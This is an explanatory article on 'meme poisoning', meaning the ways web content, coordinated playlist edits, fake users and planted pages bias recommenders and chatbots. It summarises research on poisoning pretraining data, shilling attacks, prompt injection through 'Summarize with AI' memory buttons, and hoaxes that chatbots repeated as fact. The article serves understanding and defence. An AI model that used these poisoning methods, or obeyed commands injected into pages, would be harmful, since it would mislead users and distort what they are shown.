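# Meme poisoning: how online content biases recommendation systems and language models

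## What meme poisoning means and how online content reaches an AI system

Recommendation systems choose songs, videos, products or posts for each user from catalogues too large to browse. Chat assistants do a similar job when people ask them which phone to buy, where to eat, or what happened in the news. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can therefore produce it. Both kinds of system learn from what people do and write online, and many assistants also search the web while they answer. As a result, a claim that spreads online can change what these systems suggest.

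"Meme" has its older, broad sense here: a unit of culture, such as a claim, a joke, a phrase or a story, that spreads as people copy it. "Meme poisoning" is not an established term of art. Security researchers, marketers and students of propaganda each have names for parts of the phenomenon, but no standard definition covers the whole. As a working definition, meme poisoning is a shift in what an AI system suggests that meets three conditions:

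1. The suggestion would differ if the content were not online.
2. The evidence does not warrant the difference.
3. The content arrived through ordinary publication (a post, a review, a comment, a play of a song) and not through access to the system itself.

The first condition, which concerns cause, is easier to assume than to show. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood from a forum may not have got it there, because language models also make things up. To test for cause, Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, took web pages that a search engine had returned for shopping questions and replaced a real brand name with an invented one. Models named an invented brand in 5 of 1,680 answers when given no pages and in none of 275 when given the original pages, so any increase with the altered pages must come from the change of name. Almost nobody can make this comparison outside the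 laboratory.

The third condition excludes an employee who edits a training file or a hacker who breaks into a database. *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, an early blog post by vgel, argues that a public post is enough to plant data in a model, without a break-in. Its experiment, though, added 100 copies of one example directly to a set of about 52,000 question-and-answer pairs and trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on the result. The model then recommended a fictional app to anyone who asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. This is good evidence that models learn from repeated examples, but the experiment doesn't meet the third condition, as a public post would, because the examples were put directly into the training data.

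### Four hard examples

Satire taken literally is the easiest of the four. In 2024 Google's AI search summary suggested glue for pizza. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites an article in which Jason Koebler of 404 Media traced that answer to a Reddit user's joke. This case meets all three conditions. Nobody had to lie, and the joke did no harm among readers who recognised it as one.

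Honest marketing usually doesn't count as meme poisoning. Suppose a maker of hiking boots publishes accurate specifications and asks real buyers for reviews, and an assistant starts to recommend the boots. The content changed the recommendation, but it did so by giving the assistant better information. It would count as meme poisoning if the assistant recommended the boots only because their page had a layout that was easy to quote, and left out an equally good pair whose page was harder to quote. This holds even if every sentence on the page is true, because the layout has no bearing on the quality of the boots.

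A fan campaign is harder to classify. Thousands of people who love a singer might agree to stream one song all night. Whether this is poisoning depends on what the service uses plays to estimate. If it uses them to estimate how much other listeners would enjoy the song, the coordinated plays inflate the estimate and the second condition holds. A chart that only reports what people played would still be correct.

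A campaign can also bias a model using only true statements. Adding a true fact that was missing from the web is a correction, but posting true points in favour of one company thousands of times, without ever mentioning its rival's merits, gives a model a lopsided sample. Repeating an argument adds no new evidence, so a system that grows more confident with each copy becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

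The second condition causes most of the difficulty, because people who disagree about the evidence will disagree about whether a given shift is poisoning. The judgement is easy for invented products and debunked hoaxes, but often not for politics and taste.

### Behaviour logs

A recommender doesn't need to process what a post says. The service records plays, clicks, purchases, ratings and playlist additions, trains a model on these records to predict what each user will do next, and shows the items with the highest predictions. Online content affects the model indirectly, by changing what users do. When a joke about a song leads people to play it, the service records the plays but not the joke.

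How long the effect lasts depends on the system's design. *DIET* (2026) describes how recommenders in production often train on logs that keep accumulating, with each new version inheriting the last one's parameters to preserve older preferences. This can also preserve old signals. Another common practice is to use a sliding window over each user's history so that old behaviour drops out, one of the methods listed in *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026). *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) gives the example of a shop that retrains its shared model at the end of each week on that week's data, and adjusts each customer's own part of the model after every five interactions.

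None of this gives a general figure for how long the effects of a burst of activity last. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose measuring this separately for each algorithm, by how much of an old pattern a model retains when its operator retrains it (stability) and how fast it adapts to a new one (plasticity).

Systems that learn continuously from users can also go wrong quickly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay updated itself from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours.

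The operator can delete suspicious interactions and retrain the model, but a user can do much less. YouTube lets people turn off their watch and search history so that it stops influencing recommendations, according to Google's *Manage your recommendations & search results*. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced that Instagram had begun testing a button that clears a user's recommendations. Both controls affect only one person's record, so the influence of other people's interactions remains in the shared model.

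### Web text in pretraining

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, teaches the model to predict text using an enormous corpus, mostly web pages. In post-training, developers use a far smaller set of chosen example answers and feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that a nonprofit foundation has been collecting since 2008. The September 2026 crawl holds 2.17 billion pages, by Common Crawl's count. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) explains that the foundation deliberately does not curate what it collects, so model builders use filtered versions such as C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb.

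A comment under a news article has to get past three parties to reach a model. The site owner decides whether strangers can post, the crawler determines which text it captures, and the developer chooses the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of passing all three as a product:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

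The team found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. When they replaced real comments with planted ones in the archived pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, English and quality. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of pages, or about one in 750. Even that small share could matter, because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern training corpus, and research reported by Nolan (2025) found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. The estimate is probably too high, however, because it counts every page with a detected comment system as open to posting, regardless of logins and moderators. The team also examined programmatic advertisements, which failed completely because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

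Drawing on earlier research, *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) notes that language models are more likely to memorise passages that recur in the training corpus, and that removing repeats, known as deduplication, reduces this. Deduplication works best on exact copies of whole pages. In tests by Graf and colleagues, a page-level deduplication filter made no difference to the planted comments, presumably because each appeared under a different article. A joke that people retell in their own words should be even harder to catch.

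To test whether such text changes a model, the same team wrote passages that favoured one of two real competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna, on grounds ranging from safety to cost. They added 40 passages per pair to the pretraining data of small models, repeating them to make up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the text, and tested the models on 20 passages they had not seen. The models came to assign higher probability to statements that favoured the promoted company. Post-training on clean data reduced this shift but did not eliminate it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Commercial assistants are far larger, and it is not known whether the remaining share keeps shrinking at their size.

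An effect that survives lasts as long as the model is in use, and it can return in the next model if the developer uses the same archive. Deleting the original page does not help. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a model may keep giving out a phone number after the number's owner has removed it from the web.

The archive is also hard to clean. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the foundation cannot edit published files without breaking their integrity. It instead filters the addresses in question from later crawls and hides them in its public indexes. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a trade body for US publishers demanded in June 2026 that the foundation remove its members' content, and questioned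 whether earlier removals had taken place. Developers can filter the next corpus, train the model to reject a known falsehood, or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, from approximate methods, which adjust the existing parameters and require less computation but give weaker guarantees.

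### Pages retrieved at question time

Retrieval means fetching documents when the user asks a question and giving them to the model along with the question. Luo and Chen write this step as E = S(q; W), where a search engine S searches the web W for the query q and returns a short list of pages E. The model then generates its answer from q and E. Anyone who adds a page to W that ranks high enough for q changes E, and may change the answer, without changing the model.

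The pages at the top of that list may be user-generated content, which is text that any account holder can post without an editor's approval, such as forum threads, reviews, question-and-answer posts and wiki edits. Luo and Chen collected searches about consumer products, mainly in Chinese, and found that such pages ranked first for 52% of queries and held at least one of the top three positions for 74%. A post on a large forum can rank well because the forum does, whoever wrote the post.

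False content also has more influence when few reliable pages cover the same topic. Such a topic is called a data void, and whatever has been published on it dominates the search results. The idea comes from the study of search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* applies it to chatbots that search. A false page that would compete with hundreds of sound ones on a well-covered subject may be the only page on an obscure one.

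Online content can reach an AI system quickly. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and listed its own author first. Chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. That is far too soon for a new pretraining run, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, which makes the title of Schneier's post a little misleading.

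The effect can be removed just as quickly. It lasts only while the page is online and ranks well, and the page's author, the host's moderators, the search engine or the assistant's developer can each end it without retraining a model. The main complication is that copies, including news stories about the hoax, may remain online. A crawl may also have captured the page before it was removed, in which case a later model can learn from text that is no longer on the web.

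### An assistant's stored memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences between conversations, such as a user's preference for formal replies, and these memories influence later answers to that user. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add to these memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the content and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 real companies. They counted attempts, not successes, and say that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

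An entry like this persists until somebody deletes it. Most assistants let users view and remove their saved memories, so this is in principle the easiest of the four routes to clean, though the user first has to suspect that something is wrong.

These buttons are a case of prompt injection, in which an outsider's commands are mixed in with instructions from the people the model is supposed to serve. This works because language models receive data and instructions through one channel, a weakness that NIST compares to an old class of attack on databases. A meme only makes a claim, such as "This is the best invoicing tool", which a model can weigh against other claims. "Always mention this tool first" is a command, and a well-built system should refuse to take commands from a web page. The buttons also fail the third condition because they write into the user's own prompt. An actual meme could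 enter memory if a user repeated a viral claim in conversation and the assistant saved it, but that is not what Microsoft documented.

### Neighbouring terms

Data poisoning is the best established of the related terms. NIST's glossary defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The glue answer doesn't fit this definition because the person who wrote the joke wasn't attacking anything, and the joke reached the system through search rather than training data.

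LLM grooming means flooding the web with a narrative so that language models repeat it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) credits the term to the American Sunlight Project and applies it to the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. Sources disagree on whether grooming is a form of data poisoning. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* treats it as one, while Danet's *LLM Grooming* (2025) distinguishes the two because classical poisoning corrupts datasets a developer has curated, whereas grooming floods public sources. Danet also defines grooming in a narrow sense, as the contamination of training data, and in a broad sense that includes retrieval and malicious prompts.

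Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing or placing web content so that AI assistants will cite or recommend it. Luo and Chen use the term more narrowly, for the spreading of fake content, such as invented reviews, by commercial operators. The wider sense also includes the honest boot maker, so only some GEO is poisoning.

"Memetic" also describes ideas that pass from one model to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built prompts that led an AI agent to adopt a belief, such as a passion for whale conservation, and promote it to the other agents in a shared coding project. Some of these ideas spread, though harmful ones spread less well than benign ones. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The ideas travelled through the agents' own messages and files, not the public web.

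### Intent and effect

None of the three conditions requires intent. The Reddit joke reached Google's users by accident, while the hot-dog page was one person's deliberate test. Some efforts are collective. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and reports that coordinated groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The Reddit group's follower count is a poor guide to how often such efforts work.

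It is also hard to tell from an answer whether anyone meant to manipulate the chatbot. A chatbot may cite a propaganda site because the site's owners flooded the web to get it cited, or because no reputable outlet had covered the subject, and the two answers can look identical. The remedies differ. Banning accounts can slow a coordinated group, but it does nothing about a joke posted in good faith, and a data void closes only when someone publishes better information on the subject.

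## Fans who promote a song by editing their playlists, and fake users who do the same

To suggest the next song, a music service has to estimate which songs go together. The most basic evidence is co-occurrence. If many playlists that contain song A also contain song B, a listener who has A will probably like B. Collaborative filtering, long the dominant method, works this way, predicting a person's tastes from the records of similar people. Newer systems also use order. If B usually comes right after A in playlists, it is a better suggestion for someone who has just heard A than a song that usually comes twenty places later.

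Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, describe a common design. The model represents each song s as a list of numbers, h_s. It combines the numbers for all the songs in a playlist p, taking account of their order, into a single list h_p. It then scores every song that isn't yet in the playlist:

SIM(s, p) = ⟨h_s, h_p⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two lists point in similar directions. Training adjusts the numbers so that a song scores highly after the sequences it tends to follow in real playlists. The service recommends the K songs with the highest scores. The song in place K + 1 is not recommended, so a small increase in score can make a large difference to a song just below the cutoff.

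### One added song per playlist

The same study was the first to show that ordinary listeners could exploit order in this way. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner took a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers, and trained it on a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States made between 2010 and 2017. Before training, they picked some of these playlists at random to represent an artist's fans, and inserted one new song into each. They changed nothing else, reasoning that real fans would take part only if their playlists stayed pleasant to listen to. They then counted how often the trained model recommended the song for 10,000 playlists that were not in its training data.

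The study tested two ways of choosing the position. In one, called DirLoF, each fan finds the rarest song in their own playlist and puts the new song directly after it. In the other, InClust, the fans pool their playlists, find the most common song, and put the new song directly before it. They then repeat this with the playlists that don't contain the most common song.

The study's main measure is amplification:

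Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

Here α is the share of playlists the fans edited, and S is the share of unseen playlists for which the model recommends the song. S(0) is zero because the song is new. An amplification of 1 means the song appears in recommendations exactly as often as in the training data.

| Where fans put the song | 0.02% of playlists edited | 0.1% edited | 0.2% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
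| Fixed position near the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| After the rarest song (DirLoF) | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The figures are averages over five runs, and the results vary a good deal between runs, especially for random placement. The difference between random placement and DirLoF is still large, and it is largest for the smallest group.

The song's best amplification, its share of recommendations divided by its share of playlists, was about 25. The song also got about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the training data. The second number is larger because the model recommends rare songs less often than their share of playlists would suggest, at roughly 0.6 times that share (25 divided by 40). The paper gives different figures for how many fans this takes, with 60 playlists (0.006% of the data) in its introduction and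 about 250 (0.025%) in its results section.

Either way, these are large multiples of a tiny number. At 0.025% of playlists, an amplification of 25 means the model recommends the song for about 6 playlists in every 1,000. With 60 playlists, it would be between one and two in every 1,000. That could matter a great deal to an unknown singer, but most listeners would never see the song.

DirLoF also requires the fans to know which songs are rare across the whole service, not just among themselves. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested an easily obtained substitute, the play counts that Spotify displays in its web player. Although the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2017 or earlier, a group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% kept about half.

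Each recommendation the new song gains takes the place of another song. In this experiment, songs of all levels of popularity lost recommendations, and no single artist lost much. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, the new song displaced one the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases. Standard measures of recommendation quality barely changed.

### Why rare songs are cheap to influence

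A simplified recommender that only counts which song comes next shows why DirLoF works. Suppose a rare song appears in three playlists, followed by a different song each time, so each successor has a one-in-three share. If the owners of at least two of these playlists insert the fans' song directly after the rare one, it becomes the most common successor and ranks first.

Now suppose a hit has 30,000 recorded successors, and the most common one follows it 600 times. Three edits would give the fans' song 3 of those 30,000, or 0.01%, which would change nothing. The fans would need about 600 edits to take first place, although fewer would get the song into the top K.

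Making m edits in a context with n recorded successors gives the new song a share of m/n, so sparse contexts take few edits to change. Such contexts are common, since nearly half of the tracks in the Spotify data occur only once. False claims are easy to spread in data voids because these also contain little existing content.

The real model doesn't count successors one by one. The gain presumably comes from it treating similar contexts alike, so that what it learns to recommend after one obscure song carries over to similar songs. Ranking first after a single track that appears in three playlists would add very few recommendations, because hardly anyone will ever ask for a song to follow it. The method also depends on thorough training. With 0.1% of playlists edited, DirLoF had almost no effect on a model that had gone through the data once, but an amplification of about 26 after twelve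 passes. A model that fits rare patterns closely recommends better songs to people with unusual tastes, but it is also easier to influence.

A large group of fans can also promote a song by placing it around popular songs. This strategy, InClust, starts to work when the fans edit about 0.1% of playlists, which gives them enough edits to compete around several hits at once. At 2%, its amplification is about 10, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary song that appears equally often.

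### Fake users

A much older, dishonest version of this is the shilling attack, in which someone creates fake user profiles, ratings or reviews to make a system recommend an item more or less often. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested this on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. They added between 25 and 100 fake users to 7,463 real ones. Each fake user gave the highest rating to 22 target films and also rated every other film in the catalogue. In the more effective version, these other ratings were close to each film's average, which made the fake users resemble as many real users as possible.

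In a recommender that looks for people with similar ratings, adding 100 such users raised the number of target films in a typical person's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5. A recommender that compares films with each other was much harder to manipulate. After attacks meant to promote the target films, its top 40 always contained fewer than one of them on average. The average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 on a five-point scale, so an operator who only watched overall accuracy would probably have missed the attack. Inspecting the accounts would have shown that 100 users had each rated all 3,404 films.

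Later work has tried to use fewer and more convincing accounts. In *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fake users first promote a "trigger" item that suits the target audience, and also interact with the item the attacker wants to sell, so that the recommender learns to associate the two. This had a measurable effect with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of all users, or 500 on a service with a million, whereas earlier attacks typically needed 1%, or 10,000.

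The effect was small, though. On book ratings from Amazon, at 0.05%, the attack put the item in the top 20 for 0.38% of the targeted users, while an earlier attack reached none. The team had chosen targets with similar tastes. When it chose them at random, the share of targeted users it reached fell to about 0.01%.

Fake users can now write plausible reviews as well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write them, using real reviews as examples. When they tested a recommender that uses the text of reviews, fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users put the target item in the top ten for 33% of people. With the team's earlier method, which used the much weaker GPT-2, the figure was 12%. The dataset had only 1,429 users, so 0.5% is about seven accounts, and it is hard to know what the same share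 would do on a site with a hundred million users.

Attackers can also coordinate their accounts. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a central AI agent to direct other agents, which switch roles during the campaign. They report that this achieved more promotion than earlier attacks with the same budget, and conclude that defences may need to look for whole campaigns as well as individual fake profiles.

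### How detectors look for them

The first detectors examined one profile at a time, looking for ratings far from the average or for unusually short histories. Others look for groups of accounts that resemble one another too closely or act in bursts. Recent systems also use text.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these signals in two stages. The first takes little computation and flags users whose history is very similar to another user's or who concentrate on unpopular items. The second uses a language model to predict, from the titles and descriptions of everything a flagged user has interacted with, whether a real person would have chosen that combination. Li and colleagues trained a small model for this second stage on labelled examples of real and fake users. Across six simulated attacks on each of three datasets, it caught between 99.4% and 100% of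 fake users on average and wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 0.51% of real ones. It also caught at least 96.7% of the fake users from two attacks that were not in its training data.

Those low error rates come from tests that added one fake user for every hundred real ones, and fake users can be much rarer than that. Suppose a service has a million real users and 500 fake ones, as in Mao and colleagues' cheapest attack. The detector would flag about 5,100 real users at a false alarm rate of 0.51%, and about 700 at 0.07%. In both cases most of the flagged accounts would belong to real users, and banning them automatically would do more harm than the attack.

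Machine-written profiles are harder to catch. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a detector that uses the network of users and items, the text of reviews and the timing of activity. On profiles written by AI agents, it scored 0.825 on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The paper reports 0.716 for SemanticShield on the same profiles. The comparison may be unreliable, because the paper describes SemanticShield as comparing users' reviews with a typical review, whereas Li and colleagues' system reads descriptions of the items.

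In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, the same three researchers (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) found a more basic weakness in detectors that work from a recommender's internal summary of each user. They measured how often a detector ranks a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored 0.94 or higher against invented profiles. When the researchers instead copied a real user's history and added one to three target items, the score dropped to about 0.5 on MovieLens data and dropped less on two other datasets. A much simpler check, which looks for pairs of users with nearly identical item lists, caught most of the copies and scored at least 0.92.

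A fan's edited playlist is even harder to detect than a fake profile copied from a real user. Much like the copy, it is a real history with one song added, but it has no original elsewhere on the service to match. Checking profiles one at a time will therefore find almost nothing wrong with it. The remaining clue is that many playlists gained the same song within a short period, which also happens when a song becomes popular for ordinary reasons.

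### Simulations and live platforms

Nearly all of these results come from simulations, which may make attacks look easier than they are. *Spattack* (2025) points out that several well-known attacks assume access to the complete record of users' interactions, which an outsider rarely has. Mao and colleagues write that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, where an attacker also has to pay for accounts and get past bot detection. In the playlist study, nobody edited playlists on Deezer itself, and the simulated fans were a random sample of users, while the real fans of one singer probably have similar tastes. It is unclear whether the number of edits or their share of the data would matter more on a larger service. If the share matters more, an effect that took 60 edited playlists in a million would take 6,000 in a hundred million.

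Some evidence comes from live systems, though much of it is old. Lam and Riedl mention at least two early episodes of abuse of Amazon's recommendations, and eBay users who bought good ratings from one another. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. These cases show that live recommenders can be manipulated. A well-documented campaign from 2025 or 2026, with measured effects, would be better evidence than any of the simulations, but this literature doesn't include one.

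### Whether honest fans are poisoners

The fans in the playlist study are real people with real accounts, and they like the song. Their edits clearly meet two of the three conditions in the working definition of meme poisoning, because the recommendations would differ without the edits and the fans made them through ordinary use of the service. The third condition, which concerns whether the evidence warrants the change, is harder to judge.

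A playlist is evidence of what its owner likes to hear, and in what order. A fan who adds a song where it sounds good gives the model accurate evidence of both. With DirLoF, the fan puts the song after whichever track is rarest, regardless of whether it sounds good there. Random placement gives the model the same evidence that people like the song, but it had no effect when a small group tried it. So for small groups, almost the whole effect comes from the position, which isn't evidence of taste. On this definition, strategic placement is a mild kind of meme poisoning, while simply adding a song one loves is not.

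The best argument for the fans is that the recommender was already unfair. In the playlist study's data, 10% of artists received 80% of recommendations, and songs that start out rare may never get enough exposure to become known. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, presents the method as a way to counter imbalances of power and give new artists a fairer chance. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) mathematically models users who jointly promote a suppressed item and shows that, under common assumptions about a platform's goals, effective campaigns also benefit the platform.

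This is a good argument that some campaigns improve recommendations, but not that any particular campaign does, because the method works equally well for a bad song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that established stars could use it to widen their lead, and that one person with many playlists could use it for private gain. A service could help new artists more reliably by setting aside some recommendations for rare songs and watching how listeners respond.

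### Language models that rank feeds

Some platforms now use language models to choose what people see, and these models can favour certain posts even when nobody is campaigning to promote them. In October 2025 Elon Musk announced that the language model Grok would take over ranking on X, and by November it was ordering both of the site's main feeds. The social network Bluesky has since launched Attie, which uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description.

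In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) audited GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in this role. They repeatedly gave each model 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The models saw only the text of the posts, without likes, shares or author names. Some prompts simply asked for a ranking, while others asked for the most informative, popular, engaging or controversial posts.

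All three models preferred polarised posts under nearly every instruction. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the chosen posts scored about 0.13 higher on average than the posts on offer. The gap was 0.21 when the instruction was simply to rank posts, 0.23 when it explicitly asked for debate, and 0.15 when it asked for informative posts. The models' preference for toxic language depended much more on the instruction. Claude and Gemini favoured it when asked for engaging posts and avoided it when asked for informative ones. On X, where the team used other language models to guess authors' politics, left-leaning authors' share of the chosen posts was about nine percentage points higher than their share of the pool, and right-leaning authors' share was about four points lower.

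The preference for polarised posts is consistent, but it accounts for only about 5.5% of the variation in polarisation scores. It may partly be a preference for news. Pagan and colleagues used the same classifier to score polarisation and to label topics, and the average polarisation scores for X, Bluesky and Reddit (0.45, 0.80 and 0.82) are almost identical to the share of posts about news and social concerns on each site (45%, 78% and 82%). The models also picked fewer posts about daily life. These figures don't fully separate a preference for news over daily life from a preference for the angriest posts about the news.

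The audit also didn't test Grok, and it left out the personal histories and engagement counts that a real feed would probably use. It is good evidence of the three models' default behavior but weaker evidence of what users of X see.

With a default like this, a meme's wording and subject affect its chances of being recommended even before anyone has liked or shared it. A joke about an election starts with an advantage over an equally funny one about breakfast. This happens without anyone planting content, so it isn't meme poisoning in itself. Pagan and colleagues suspect that the models share the preference because they learned from similar text, but they did not test this. The next recommender could also pick up the preference, because its training logs would include clicks on the posts the earlier model chose.

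## Jokes and hoaxes that chatbots repeated as fact

A recommender that promotes a joke shows people the original post, so they can see who posted it and how others reacted. A chatbot or AI search feature instead writes a new answer, which can present the joke as serious advice. This happened in four well-known episodes between 2024 and 2026. Nobody was trying to fool an AI system in the first, but the last involved a Reddit group that exists for that purpose.

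### Glue on pizza

In 2024, Google had just begun showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, above its ordinary search results. When someone asked how to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza, the summary suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". The suggestion came from an old joke by the Reddit user Fucksmith, who is named in the title of 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*. The $60 million was for access to Reddit's posts, which include many jokes as well as a lot of practical advice.

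The commenter was joking with other Reddit users, years before AI Overviews existed. The summary presented the suggestion as a cooking tip, without the username or the rest of the thread.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania and planted it online. It was a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She had been teaching students where language models get their data, and wanted an example they could follow from its first mention online to a chatbot's answer, she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The first blog post about bixonimania appeared on Medium on 16 March 2024. Two preprints, papers posted online before peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May.

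The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the university doesn't exist. In one paper, the team wrote that the entire paper, including its participants, was made up. They also thanked colleagues aboard the starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, among the funders.

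Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's reporting in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

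Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. A language model might call any disease-like name an intriguing and rare condition, even if it had found nothing about it. Gemini's answer is stronger because it gave the cause that the team had invented, although a question that mentioned blue light could have prompted it.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data from Common Crawl, but the April answers probably came from live search. They appeared within about six weeks of the first blog post, which is very little time for a crawl, a training run and a release. The first preprint had been online for only four days when April ended, so the blog posts alone may have been enough to produce those answers. Later answers could have come from training data, search or both.

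The fake disease was also less prominent in the chatbot's answers than most retellings suggest. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without naming bixonimania, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen, and even then it listed other conditions first.

### A ranking of hot-dog eaters

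In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested a tip that one blog post could change what AI assistants say. He spent 20 minutes writing a hoax post, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which reported the results of an invented championship in South Dakota. It ranked Germain first, ahead of some made-up reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear. Within a day, chatbots were repeating its claims.

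Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude did not. This result shows little about Claude, because an assistant that repeats half of all such hoaxes would still pass a single test half the time, and Claude may not have found the post.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he had also published a list of invented traffic officers who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for the topic during the recording, and Google's summary named two of the officers, including a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland. This was a small replication by a different person on a different topic.

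The other test failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article about a later contest, in Paris, that she had supposedly won, but the assistant she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to the several pages that now supported his claim, including his own BBC story, which repeated the ranking to say it was false. If he is right, the debunking helped keep him ranked first, and later hoaxers face competition that he didn't.

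Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Critics he spoke to thought the companies were doing too little.

### A presidential death from rabies

The data-poisoning subreddit r/poisonai dates from January 2026, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide). Its members write absurd news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One story claimed that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. Others claimed that JD Vance had died of rabies and that Donald Trump had also died of it on 7 June after Vance bit him.

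By 25 June, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's Search Assist was telling users that both men were dead. The summary cited an article from a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report that had nothing to do with the story. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 a fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, that had taken the story from the Reddit group. The original joke was therefore the answer's only real source. Tom's Guide describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, but this is almost certainly wrong.

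DuckDuckGo's Search Assist seems to have retrieved a false page and summarised it fairly accurately. Its answer cited a page that made the claim, and appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death. Several accounts misdescribe what happened. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the answer to poisoned training data, and Tom's Guide calls it a hallucination.

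It is less clear what users had to ask to get this answer. A screenshot in *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*, published by the partisan site The Western Journal, shows the question "When did Trump die of rabies?", which assumes the falsehood. Gray reports that the assistant made the same claim when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be a more serious failure, because people ask this whenever a rumour spreads.

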